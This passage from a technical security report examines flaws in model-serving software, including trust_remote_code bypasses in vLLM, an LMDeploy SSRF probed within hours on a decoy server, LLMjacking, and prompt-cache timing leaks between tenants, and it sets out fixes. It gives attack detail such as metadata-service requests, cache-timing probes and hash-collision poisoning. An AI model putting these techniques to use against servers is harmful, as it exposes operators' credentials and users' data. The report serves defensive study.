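Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the project's advisory, notes that the common code-checking tools Bandit and Ruff warn about this use of `assert`. The developers of Django, a web framework, had already removed all such checks from their own code. The suggested repair is to raise the error from an ordinary `if` statement, which Python never skips. The fix came out in version 0.22.0.

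An attack works only if the operator loads the malicious model, runs Python in optimized mode and uses a cross-encoder design such as BERT. The advisory says that production use of optimized mode is documented, but gives no figure for how common it is.

The advisory also doesn't establish that the missing check, though plainly a mistake, is enough to give an attacker "arbitrary code execution". The import function can load only modules that Python can already find on the machine, and vLLM calls the result without arguments, whereas a pickle can supply them. To run commands of their choosing, the attacker would need either to get a file onto the machine first or to find an installed function that does harm when called with no arguments.

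### Affected versions

| Flaw | What went wrong | Affected versions | Fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Nemotron configuration loaded code from a second repository | All before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 | 7.1 or 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM ran auto_map code without checking the setting | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 0.14.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-27893, also listed as CVE-2026-4944 | Two model files fixed the setting to "true" | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 | 8.8 |
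| CVE-2026-41523 | Python skipped the check in optimized mode | All before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 | 7.5 |

If these ranges are correct, no release before 0.18.0 fully enforced trust_remote_code. The range for CVE-2025-66448 probably goes back too far, since it begins with vLLM's first release and the flaw was in support for a much newer model. But an operator who installed 0.11.1 to fix that flaw was still exposed to all the other flaws.

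### Why the setting failed repeatedly

vLLM has no single point that all model-supplied code must pass through. It can load such code while reading a configuration, choosing a model class, building an image component or preparing pictures, and each of these places had to apply the setting for itself. Every fix repaired the place that someone had reported. The advisory for CVE-2026-27893 observes that both earlier fixes were present and working, but on "different code paths".

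vLLM bypassed Transformers' own check in two ways. The library's usual loading functions, such as AutoConfig and AutoModel, check trust_remote_code before they fetch any Python. In the two auto_map flaws, vLLM called a lower-level function that fetches and imports a class without this check. In the Nemotron and Kimi files, it used functions that do check, but passed them "true" instead of the operator's setting.

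The obvious remedy is to put the check inside the function that imports the code, so that a programmer who adds a new model can't forget it. This would have stopped both auto_map flaws. To stop the third as well, the check would have to read the operator's setting directly rather than accept a value from the caller, which would have passed "true".

The function behind the assert flaw has the same weakness. It does no checking of its own, and about 20 places in vLLM use it to import something by name. The fix protects activation functions, but a programmer who passes the function another value from a model's configuration could create a similar flaw.

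### The same problem in Hugging Face's libraries

Hugging Face made this mistake in Diffusers, its library for image-generation models. The library checked trust_remote_code in the function that downloads a model instead of where it loads the code. OSV's *Diffusers* explains that anything that bypassed the download function also bypassed the check. In one case, loading a model from a local copy bypassed it.

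In *FaceHugger*, Gal Zaban and Ido Shani (2026) of Zafran Security, which sells tools for managing security risks, reported further ways around it. The library made two separate requests when it fetched a model and checked the configuration only in the first. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that the gap between the requests was about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests. An attacker who changed the configuration during that gap could get unchecked code to run. Targeting a particular victim would be difficult, but the owner of a popular repository could make the change briefly, undo it and expect to catch some of the people downloading at that moment.

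Hugging Face moved the check to the code-loading step in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026. According to Mascellino, this closed all the variants researchers had identified. This fix is the best evidence that a check in one place would help vLLM too.

vLLM depends on Transformers to load model code, and Transformers has also had failures. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a single configuration field that made the library run a stranger's code even with trust_remote_code off. The attack worked for about six months of releases, but only if the user had also installed the kernels package. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a case where the untrusted model's own configuration could override trust_remote_code.

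Another Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-80047, is less direct. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 save one kind of model-supplied Python file before asking the user for permission. If the user refuses, the library does not run the file but leaves it in a cache folder, where a later model load might use it. CERT/CC knew of no patch on 1 September 2026 and advised users to check or clear the cache. A Transformers flaw can reach a vLLM server only if vLLM calls the affected function.

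### How serious are these flaws?

An attacker can't exploit any of these flaws by sending the server a request, and must wait for someone to load the attacker's model. NVD describes CVE-2026-41523 as open to "any unauthenticated attacker", which is true only in the sense that someone can publish a model on Hugging Face without an account on the victim's server. The phrase "does not require API access" in the advisory for CVE-2026-22807 means much the same thing. An API key or a firewall around the server's ports wouldn't prevent the attack, but a server that only loads genuine, unaltered models is not at risk.

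CVSS gives a flaw a lower score if exploiting it requires user interaction, such as loading a malicious model. The multiplier for user interaction drops from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers a 9.8 to 8.8. The flaw in vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser also scores 8.8, but only because the multiplier for needing an account happens to be 0.62 too. An attacker with an account could have exploited the parser flaw on a chosen server at any time, while someone who publishes a malicious model has much less control over who loads it or when.

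Analysts also applied the formula inconsistently. Wiz's *CVE-2025-66448* lists 8.8 from NVD and 7.1 from GitHub for the same flaw. The lower score is based on a difficult attack by someone with a basic account, but the advisory calls the flaw critical and describes an attack that needs only two repositories and a victim who loads one of them. For the assert flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) gives 7.5, based on a difficult attack by someone without an account. This seems fair, since most of the conditions are outside the attacker's control.

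An attacker could realistically get someone to load a malicious model. Engineers routinely try new models within hours of their release, and an attacker could imitate a well-known publisher or take over its account. Mascellino's article links to an earlier report of a malicious Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's name. In its note on CVE-2026-4944, dated 28 May 2026, CISA recorded a proof of concept but no known attacks, and judged that attackers could not automate the exploit.

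The greatest risk was to users who relied on the setting, such as a team that tests dozens of unfamiliar models and leaves trust_remote_code off for safety. A service that lets customers run any Hugging Face model would be at even greater risk, because an attacker could ask it to load the malicious one.

Red Hat advises operators to load only trusted models and to block access to untrusted Hugging Face repositories. Blocking would have been particularly effective against CVE-2025-66448, because vLLM had to download the malicious code from a second repository. It would not help if the code was already in a folder of approved models, so someone still has to check what goes into it.

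## The LMDeploy flaw exploited within 13 hours

On 22 April 2026 an attacker tried a newly published LMDeploy flaw on a decoy server belonging to Sysdig, a cloud security software company. This is one of very few recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in a model server itself. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, is an SSRF like the one in TorchServe, but LMDeploy fetched images, while TorchServe fetched models and ran their code.

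### How the flaw worked

LMDeploy can serve models that answer questions about pictures, and it downloads any picture that a client links to. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), the download function checked only that the address began with "http", so it accepted internal addresses, including those of the metadata service and other programs on the same machine. LMDeploy also listened on all interfaces and required no API key by default, so a stranger could often exploit the flaw.

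Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the flaw and tested it on 4 February 2026, the same day he reported SGLang's open broker. NVD's *CVE-2026-33626 Detail* lists every version before 0.12.3 as affected. The Hacker News (2026) gave the range as 0.12.0 and earlier, which could have misled operators running 0.12.1 or 0.12.2.

The advisory's attack scenario ends with the attacker receiving cloud credentials, but Stepansky's published test doesn't show this. He called the download function directly, on one machine, with an address containing the text "stolen_data=AWS_SECRET_KEY", and a program listening at that address received the request. He had typed that text himself, so the test proves only that the function will visit any address.

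To steal credentials, an attacker would also need to get the reply back. The metadata service replies with text, but LMDeploy is meant to load an image here, and an image decoder would normally reject text. The flaw's score of 7.5 is based on a total loss of confidentiality, which neither Orca's test nor Sysdig's account demonstrates. Finding out which internal services exist is much easier, because open and closed ports usually produce different errors.

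### Ten requests in eight minutes

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives the whole session, which lasted eight and a half minutes:

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did | What it could reveal on a real server |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35:22 | Sent the server to AWS's metadata service | The cloud role attached to the machine |
| 03:37:45 | Sent it to its own port 6379 | Whether Redis, a database often used as a cache, was running |
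| 03:41:07 | Sent it to an address at requestrepo.com | Whether the server could reach outside sites |
| By 03:41:58 | Opened the front page, downloaded the list of API endpoints and sent a prompt without a picture | What else the server offered |
| 03:42:35 | Called a cluster-control endpoint | Whether it required a login |
| 03:43:17 | Sent the server to its own port 8080 | A second web interface |
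| 03:43:36 | Sent it to its own port 3306 | A MySQL database |
| 03:43:53 | Sent it to its own port 80 | An ordinary web server |

The service at requestrepo.com records every request to a one-off address created by the user. A request from the target would have shown the attacker that the flaw was exploitable, even if LMDeploy's own reply contained nothing useful.

The cluster-control endpoint, `/distserve/p2p_drop_connect`, disconnects one machine from another in disaggregated serving. It required no login by default, so a stranger could have interrupted the service. But the attacker sent an empty request, and the endpoint needs the name of the machine to disconnect. Sysdig takes the request as a sign that the attacker understood how LMDeploy divides work between machines. A simpler explanation is that the attacker had downloaded the list of endpoints about a minute earlier and was trying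 one out.

Sysdig also noticed the attacker switching between two models, and suggests this was because some models refuse suspicious input. A refusal would not have prevented the download, since LMDeploy has to fetch the picture before the model can process it. The attacker may instead have been checking which models the server offered. Sysdig describes the last three requests as a scripted sweep, but they came 19 and 17 seconds apart, which would also fit a person typing.

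The attacker never followed up the first request. On AWS, the address in that request returns only the name of the machine's role, and getting the keys requires a second request containing that name. Either the decoy's reply contained nothing usable, or the attacker was only probing.

### Three ways to time the attack

The figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes starts when the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The information was public before that:

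| Where it appeared | Time (UTC) | Time until the first request |
|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy's own GitHub page | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| NVD | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| GitHub's main advisory database | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig leaves out the first date because GitHub has no easy way to search the advisories on individual projects' pages. This is reasonable for an attacker watching the whole field, but one interested in LMDeploy could have read the advisory three and a half days before the attack. NVD is easy to search, and its entry named the vulnerable function and file, so 30 hours is at least as fair a figure as 12.5.

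The interval could also overstate the time to the first attack. Sysdig set up the decoy after the advisory came out and recorded the first attack on that decoy, so someone may have attacked a real LMDeploy server earlier without anyone noticing. With any of these figures, a company that installs security updates once a month would have been too late.

### Did the attacker need a language model?

Sysdig argues that language models are shortening the time between an advisory and an attack, because an attacker can paste a detailed advisory into a model and ask for an exploit. It says no public exploit code for LMDeploy existed on GitHub or in any major collection at the time.

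Sysdig observed only the requests that reached its decoy, which don't show how the attacker prepared them. Current AI models could write an exploit this simple, but copying the complete sample request in the advisory would have been enough. The attacker's first request used the same model name and metadata address as the sample. CISA had also recorded that a proof of concept existed, in a note that MITRE dates to 21 April, about ten hours before the attack.

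The match makes it very likely that the attacker was working from the advisory. This supports Sysdig's broader point that attackers read advisories even for fairly obscure software. LMDeploy had 7,798 stars on GitHub, roughly a tenth as many as vLLM.

### One attacker and one decoy

All ten requests came from a single address in Hong Kong, which Sysdig notes may have been a rented machine or a proxy. The only known target was a decoy, so The Hacker News's report that the flaw had "come under active exploitation in the wild" is accurate only if attacks on decoys count.

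The attacker may have been a security researcher rather than a criminal, since researchers use callback services such as requestrepo.com to confirm SSRF flaws without taking anything. However, the callback would have been enough to confirm the flaw, and the attacker also requested cloud credentials and tried a command that disconnects machines.

### Session tokens and outbound limits

The original version of AWS's metadata service, IMDSv1, responds to any program on the machine that requests the right address. The newer version, IMDSv2, requires the program to first get a session token by sending a PUT request, rather than the GET request used to fetch a page or a picture. The program must then include the token as a header in its request for credentials.

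Amazon's metadata service blocks this attack if the operator sets `httpTokens=required`, which makes it refuse requests without a token. LMDeploy's image loader sends only GET requests, and the attacker controls only the URL, so the attacker can't make the loader request a token or attach one. Without that setting, the machine may still accept requests that have no token. Google's and Microsoft's clouds require a special header, which the attacker can't add either, so the advisory's claim that the flaw exposes their metadata services is doubtful.

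Session tokens give much less protection against remote code execution, since an attacker who can run commands can send a PUT request too. Sysdig therefore also recommends setting the hop limit to 1. The reply that carries the token can then cross only one network link, so it can't reach a container on Docker's default network, which is two links away. The limit doesn't help if the container shares the host machine's network, as it does in SGLang's Docker Compose file and NVIDIA's quick-start example for Triton.

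Limits on outbound traffic would have blocked the callback to requestrepo.com. Sysdig suggests letting a model server contact only the storage that holds its models and the service that collects its logs. That is easy for a text model but awkward for a vision model whose users send links to pictures on the web. The operator would have to either make users upload the pictures or have a separate program download them.

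Six of the attacker's ten requests used the flaw. Requiring a session token would have stopped one of the six, and restricting outbound traffic would have stopped another. The other four targeted the server itself, and such traffic never reaches a cloud firewall. Version 0.12.3 blocks them by refusing internal addresses. Operators who could not update could have used a proxy to strip image URLs from requests, and could have set passwords on Redis and MySQL.

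### Stealing the use of a model

Most recorded attacks on model servers don't involve a software flaw. An attacker finds a server with no login, sends it ordinary prompts and leaves the operator to pay for the GPU time. Security companies call this LLMjacking. The remedy is to require a login, since a fully updated server without one is just as exposed as an old one.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys imitating Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. Two addresses produced 80,469 of these sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. Their operators sent prompts such as "hi" and "How many states are there in the United States?" to see which models would answer. These prompts don't exploit any flaw. GreyNoise thinks the operators were looking for badly configured proxies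 that would give them free access to commercial models. It regards them as professional criminals because attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws in other software had previously come from the same addresses.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 sessions over 40 days and traced some of them to a business they called Operation Bizarre Bazaar. According to Techzine, one part of the operation scanned for exposed servers, another tested them, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold the access at a discount through Discord and Telegram. The operation's targets included Ollama servers without a login and OpenAI-style APIs on port 8000, vLLM's default. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who ran their own AI work through other people's servers, and compares this with using stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

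GreyNoise's decoys also recorded a smaller campaign that did resemble the LMDeploy attack. Attackers told Ollama to download a model from an address they controlled and waited to see whether it connected. The campaign used 62 source addresses in 27 countries and peaked at 1,688 sessions over two days at Christmas. GreyNoise concluded that security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible, because the attackers used a standard callback service and nearly all the traffic appeared to come from the same tool.

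### What is in CISA's catalogue

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that it has evidence attackers have exploited. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, which copies the catalogue and adds some other exploited flaws, had 1,809 entries in November 2026. Its list of vendors doesn't include vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA, PyTorch, Ollama or LMDeploy's developer, InternLM. It does include several products that run alongside model servers or underneath them:

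| Product | Connection with model servers | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPUStack | Runs vLLM or SGLang on groups of GPU machines | CVE-2026-102895, administrator access without a login |
| Starlette | Web framework that vLLM is built on | CVE-2026-48710, mishandled web requests |
| Ray | Spreads vLLM's work across machines | CVE-2025-62593, remote code execution |
| MLflow | Manages models before and after deployment | CVE-2026-64849, SSRF |
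| LiteLLM | Gateway that passes requests to many model providers | CVE-2026-42208, CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-59822 |

GPUStack, the closest to a model server, treated any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. KIberblick's *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* (2026) explains that a reverse proxy on the same machine made every request from the internet appear to come from that machine, so every visitor became an administrator. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy as protection, but with GPUStack it let visitors bypass the login. An attacker could also get in without a proxy by sending a forged header.

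Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) credits Javier Sixto of ulex.fr with reporting that attackers had broken into a GPUStack 2.1.1 installation. They registered their own inference backends, which opened reverse shells. GPUStack lets administrators add backends by design, so once the attackers had administrator access, they did not need another vulnerability to do this.

GPUStack's developers had released the fix, version 2.2.0, in June and published their advisory on 31 July. NVD did not list the flaw until 4 November, and CISA added it to the catalogue on 9 November, 101 days after the advisory. According to Lee (2026), in *Weekly Security Brief*, an attacker could create administrator keys that keep working after the update and read the credentials GPUStack stored for cloud providers.

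The Starlette flaw probably caused the vLLM login bypass that X41 found, but the reported attacks were on LiteLLM. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes how attackers combined the Starlette flaw with one in LiteLLM to run commands without a login, and cites outside researchers who linked the Qilin ransomware group to this method. On Wiz's decoys, attackers installed cryptominers and read LiteLLM's master key from memory. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Microsoft also documented break-ins involving LiteLLM in August 2026, including credential theft.

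LiteLLM is an attractive target because it can hold a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and an attacker can use or sell those keys elsewhere. A server running a single open model may offer little besides GPU time, which an attacker can often get without exploiting a flaw.

The difference may also reflect where security companies put their decoys. Wiz ran a decoy for Ollama and reported no exploitation of a flaw in Ollama, but it names no decoys for vLLM, SGLang or Triton. An attacker who broke into one of those servers through an internal socket on a private network would never touch a public decoy, and CISA would learn of the attack only if the victim noticed and reported it.

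## Data leaks between users who share a server

A model server that handles many users can leak data between them even if nobody breaks into it. The best-documented leak is through timing. If a reply starts unusually soon, another user has probably just sent the same text. A more serious fault would make the server compute one user's answer from another user's cached data.

### How users' data shares memory

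vLLM divides the GPU memory for its KV cache into blocks, each of which typically holds the results for 16 tokens. A block table records which blocks belong to which request. When the scheduler puts requests from two users, Alice and Bob, into one batch, the GPU processes both in the same step. Only the block table ensures that Bob's answer uses Bob's blocks.

To reuse a block, vLLM has to recognise text that it has already processed. It does this with a hash, a number calculated from the tokens in the block. Each hash also depends on the one before it:

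h₁ = H(tokens 1–16)

h₂ = H(h₁, tokens 17–32)

h₃ = H(h₂, tokens 33–48)

Two prompts can therefore share only the cached blocks that come before the first block in which they differ. If Bob changes the first word of a long document, none of the later blocks will match.

### A worked example

Suppose Alice, a lawyer, pastes an unpublished merger agreement of 2,119 tokens into an AI assistant. Bob uses the same service, has a leaked copy of the agreement, and wants to know whether anybody else is working on it.

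1. Alice sends the agreement. The server takes 500 milliseconds to process it and produce the first token of its reply, and it caches 132 full blocks.
2. Bob sends the same text, followed by a short question. The server reuses the 132 blocks, which cover 2,112 tokens, and processes only the last seven tokens and the question. His first token arrives after about 110 milliseconds.
3. Bob sends an unrelated text of the same length for comparison and waits 500 milliseconds. He concludes that someone recently sent the agreement, though not who.

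The 500 milliseconds is invented, but measurements support the ratio. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) measured the time to the first token with a cached prefix of 2,119 tokens at 0.22 of the uncached time. With 1,447 tokens the ratio was 0.37, so shorter prefixes give a weaker signal. Faster GPUs also weaken it because they process uncached text more quickly. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, NVIDIA's H100 effectively eliminated the leak.

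Bob would find it much harder to discover text that he doesn't already have. If the time saved is proportional to the number of tokens, one more matching block saves about 3 milliseconds:

390 ms ÷ 2,112 tokens × 16 tokens ≈ 3 ms

Ordinary variation in an internet connection can easily hide that difference. Bob would also have to guess every token in the block correctly to see it.

### Tests on commercial services

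In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They sent 5,000 random letters from a victim account, then sent a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of those letters from an attacker account. They collected 250 response times this way and compared them with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference only if it would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

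Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared the cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the researchers found this sharing only in an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation. A test cost less than $10. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes.

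Gu and colleagues showed that one customer could detect another's prompt, but the researchers acted as both customers. They also tried and failed to recover unknown prompts one token at a time. A single wrong token ends such an attempt, and they could not reliably detect one extra cached token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

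*Mirage* (2026) describes the same search as a way to recover a secret "one token or span at a time". According to Gu and colleagues, an earlier demonstration of prompt recovery ran on a local machine, cleared the cache between measurements and needed more than 200 measurements per token. They think an attacker might do better when the prompt follows a known template with a blank for a personal detail, because there would be far fewer possibilities to test.

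#### One account for many customers

Providers responded by sharing each cache only within a single account, but this doesn't separate the customers of a reseller that sends all their requests through its own account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, in November and December 2025 by sending prompts from two accounts through it to Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI. Fahey also tested the providers directly.

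Fahey concluded that Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI did not share cached prompts between accounts when accessed directly. Through OpenRouter, all three did to some extent. Groq's responses include the number of tokens that came from the cache, so the attacker didn't need to measure response times, and they showed a match every time. On Fireworks, the sharing was visible in response times, which were about 42 milliseconds shorter on average. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests matched, far below Fahey's 50% threshold for a detection, but the prompts were random, so even a few matches are good evidence of sharing.

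The sharing stopped when each user supplied their own provider key, which OpenRouter allows. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing after granting access.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, argue that even requests within one account need to be separated from each other. Someone with a stolen key could probe the owner's prompts, and malicious instructions on a web page could make an AI agent do the same. In tests on their own servers, the leak was real but weak. An attacker in the victim's account picked the victim's prompt from eight candidates in 28% of trials, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

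### vLLM's timing flaw and the cache salt

vLLM's developers disclosed the timing leak in their own software in May 2025 as CVE-2025-46570. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reproduces the advisory. The tests used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one GPU, with blocks of only two tokens. The advisory gives the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cache hit looks faster than a randomly chosen miss. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

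The AUC was 0.99 with eight matching tokens and 0.571 with one. The second result is barely better than chance, so the advisory is too generous in saying it lets an attacker "reasonably distinguish" cache hits from misses. Since one token doesn't fill a two-token block, there may have been no cache hit to detect. The 0.99 is convincing for that set-up, but most servers use larger blocks and attackers usually measure over a network, so the severity score of 2.6 seems fair.

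MITRE's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists version 0.9.0 as the fix. This version lets a request include a cache salt, an extra value that vLLM adds to the first hash:

h₁ = H(salt, tokens 1–16)

Every later hash depends on h₁, so a different salt changes all of them. If Alice and Bob have different salts, their identical copies of the agreement produce no matching blocks, and Bob waits 500 milliseconds whether or not Alice has sent hers.

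The salt is optional, so installing 0.9.0 doesn't by itself separate users. The salt also has to be secret. If Alice's salt were her username and clients could choose their own salts, Bob could send hers. A gateway in front of vLLM should therefore assign each user a random salt and overwrite any that the client sends.

Salting slows the server somewhat, but users can still reuse their own conversation history, which *Governing the KV Cache* identifies as the largest source of reuse. The server can no longer process a company's standard instructions once for everybody. When Sun and Xiao separated users by account, the server kept 95% of its maximum throughput on one workload and 80% on another, in which more of the reuse was between accounts.

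Sun and Xiao's own system keeps the cache shared. When a request reuses another customer's cached blocks, the system delays the first token until it would have arrived without them. The GPU still avoids the repeated computation, and the server kept 98% of its throughput on both workloads. The defence works only if customers can't detect each other's load on the server, and Sun and Xiao found no sign that they could on Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's APIs.

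The salt also introduced a flaw. The Hacker News reports that a malformed salt could crash vLLM when it used LMCache's separate cache server. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-105756, in version 0.30.0 in September 2026.

### When two prompts have the same hash

Two different texts can produce the same hash (a collision), and vLLM would then use the cached results of one to answer a question about the other. *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a copy of vLLM's advisory published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, explains how an attacker might cause a collision on purpose.

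vLLM used Python's built-in `hash()` function, and its calculation included the hash of `None`, Python's value for "nothing". Before Python 3.12 this number was hard to predict, but version 3.12 made it a constant. An attacker who knew a prompt that other people used could therefore calculate its hashes in advance, look for a different text with the same hash, and send that text first. The next person to use the prompt could get an answer based partly on the attacker's text.

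CVE-2025-25183 would let an attacker alter answers rather than read prompts, because the attacker must already know the victim's prompt. The advisory describes no successful attack, and the flaw has the same severity score as the timing flaw, 2.6. Version 0.7.2 starts the calculation from a random value each time vLLM runs. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183* lists no workaround for older versions.

Accidental collisions remain possible but extremely rare. The advisory estimates one in a trillion requests for a cache that holds 50,000 prompts with an average length of 300. It doesn't show the calculation, but 16-token blocks and 64-bit hashes give almost the same figure:

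Cached blocks = 50,000 × 300 ÷ 16 = 937,500

Comparisons per request = 937,500 × 300 ÷ 16 ≈ 17.6 million

Chance of a collision = 17.6 million ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in a trillion

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would also make deliberate collisions impractical, but the developers kept their existing function because a cryptographic one would be slower and use more memory.

### Fuzzing vLLM and SGLang

Fuzzing means sending a program many varied inputs to see what makes it fail. Zhao and colleagues, who reported the 15 potential vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, called their fuzzer GRIEF. Its input is a timetable of requests that specifies who sends what and when, and who cancels halfway. GRIEF varies these timetables by shifting times, adding and removing requests, and splicing timetables together. It then checks for crashes, delays and answers that change when they shouldn't.

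A changed answer may only reflect rounding errors, which can make a language model choose a different word. GRIEF therefore repeats the run and looks at the first word that differs. It dismisses the case if the original word was almost as likely as the new one.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of vLLM and SGLang, on servers they controlled. Their breakdown adds up to 13 faults, and they don't explain the difference from 15:

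| Kind of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted shared state | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One user slows down others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three kinds can affect other users. In one vLLM test, a single client sending one valid request at a time almost stopped the service for eight others. Those eight had completed 3,618 requests beforehand, but only 16 of their requests received even a first token during the 47-minute attack. Only the seven faults in the first row concern users' data, because they could make one request change the answer to another.

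#### Did data cross between users?

The researchers studied one of those seven in detail, a vLLM fault listed as CVE-2026-7141. They gave the model school maths problems while a second client sent requests designed to trigger the fault. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her own mother. The correct answer is 87. In all ten trials of the attack, the model left out the 24 and answered 63.

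Zhao and colleagues conclude that the fault doesn't behave like a direct leak of text. The numbers in the wrong answer, 48 and 15, both come from the victim's own problem, and the wrong answers stayed exactly the same when the researchers replaced the attacker's text with two quite different texts. These results don't support the paper's description, in one place, of this kind of error as a value "copied from another request".

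The vulnerability may not be a fault in the cache. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), updated in August, marks it as disputed and notes that the proposed patch didn't fix it. The entry quotes a third party who suggests the attacker's requests merely changed how vLLM grouped its work, which changed the rounding. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still marked the vulnerability as disputed in late October.

Rounding would explain why the attacker's text made no difference. But GRIEF is designed to discard rounding errors, and the answers stayed correct when an ordinary request ran alongside the victim's. A similar vLLM report also suggests a real fault, though it may concern a different bug. In it, the GitHub user parasol-aser proposed a fix for answers that varied between runs even in vLLM's deterministic mode, and blamed block tables that still contained entries from earlier requests. The cause of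 the wrong answers in CVE-2026-7141 is therefore unresolved, but nobody has shown that the bug revealed one user's text to another.

### GIFT and ownership of GPU memory

In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed one user's data reaching another on a vLLM server that they had deliberately compromised. They used a known remote code execution flaw in an old version to replace the function that looks up a request's KV cache blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two simulated users wrote "Hello, I am Alice" and "Hello, I am Bob", both received a reply beginning "Hello, Alice!".

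An attacker who can run code on a server has simpler ways to read prompts. But the test shows that software can make the GPU mix users' data, and an ordinary bug in the block table could have the same effect.

GIFT is their proposed defence. It takes control of the GPU away from vLLM and gives it to a small monitor program in a separate virtual machine:

1. Each user's device converts the prompt to tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. vLLM schedules the request without being able to read it.
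2. The monitor decrypts the tokens, puts them in GPU memory and records who owns each region.
3. Before each GPU operation, the monitor applies a rule that states which inputs affect which outputs. If the inputs belong to Alice, so does the output. If an operation would combine Alice's data with Bob's, the monitor refuses to run it.
4. The monitor encrypts the result with its owner's key before returning it to vLLM.

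The researchers worked out these rules in advance for 29 families of GPU operations, so the monitor can check ownership on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier work, which keeps the overhead low. GIFT reduced vLLM's maximum throughput by up to 4.1%, whereas an earlier system that tracked data inside the GPU made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. A version of GIFT that also protects data from the cloud provider had an overhead of up to 10.7%.

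Shi and colleagues explain why GIFT should stop the Alice and Bob attack, but they don't report running the attack against it. They measured only performance. GIFT also needs a new rule, written partly by hand, for each new kind of GPU operation, and it needs client software that can encrypt tokens.

The researchers exclude timing leaks as a separate problem. GIFT would probably stop the timing leak in the worked example anyway, because its rules appear to forbid Bob's request from using Alice's blocks. But that would also prevent users from sharing cached instructions, and the researchers don't list prefix caching among the features switched on in their tests. A service that depends on such sharing could lose much more than 4.1%.

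### The LMCache reports

One GitHub user opened six security reports on 6 October 2026, including one alleging that strangers can read different tenants' cached data in LMCache. According to The Hacker News, the reports relied on the user's own proof-of-concept claims, and a day later the maintainers had not confirmed or fixed any of the reported issues.

The claim that LMCache's server leaks tenants' data apparently still has no CVE of its own. It is plausible, because the server is designed to serve cached data and its main socket required no login. Version 0.5.6 may not have added a login requirement, so if the claim is true, updating may not have stopped the leak.

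### Real services and laboratory tests

| Leak | Where researchers showed it | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Cache timing between unrelated customers | Seven commercial services, 2024 | That another account had sent the same text |
| Cache sharing through OpenRouter | Three commercial providers, 2025 | The same |
| Recovery of an unknown prompt from timing | Simulation | The prompt, under favourable conditions |
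| Hash collision in vLLM | Nowhere | Nothing |
| Wrong answers from vLLM, CVE-2026-7141 | The researchers' own server | No text from another user |
| Mixed KV cache blocks | A compromised vLLM test server | Another user's name |

The tests on commercial services used only the researchers' own prompts. In March 2023, however, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a fault in a library for Redis, where it cached user information, although Shi and colleagues cite it as a leak in the serving system. Because the fault was in the application around the model, neither GIFT nor a cache salt would have prevented it.

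A prefix cache has also malfunctioned on Groq's commercial service. In the forum thread *Qwen3-32B starts hallucinating when CCU increases*, a customer reported that a model began to produce strange text when more than four simulated users sent requests at once. A reply blamed a problem with prefix caching and announced a fix, but didn't explain whether the strange text came from other customers' cached data.

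## How server flaws reach managed cloud services

Many companies depend on a model server they never chose or installed. They deploy a model through Amazon, Google or a software vendor, and the server comes with the service. If researchers find a flaw in that server, the developers' fix protects these companies only after someone applies it to the copy they use.

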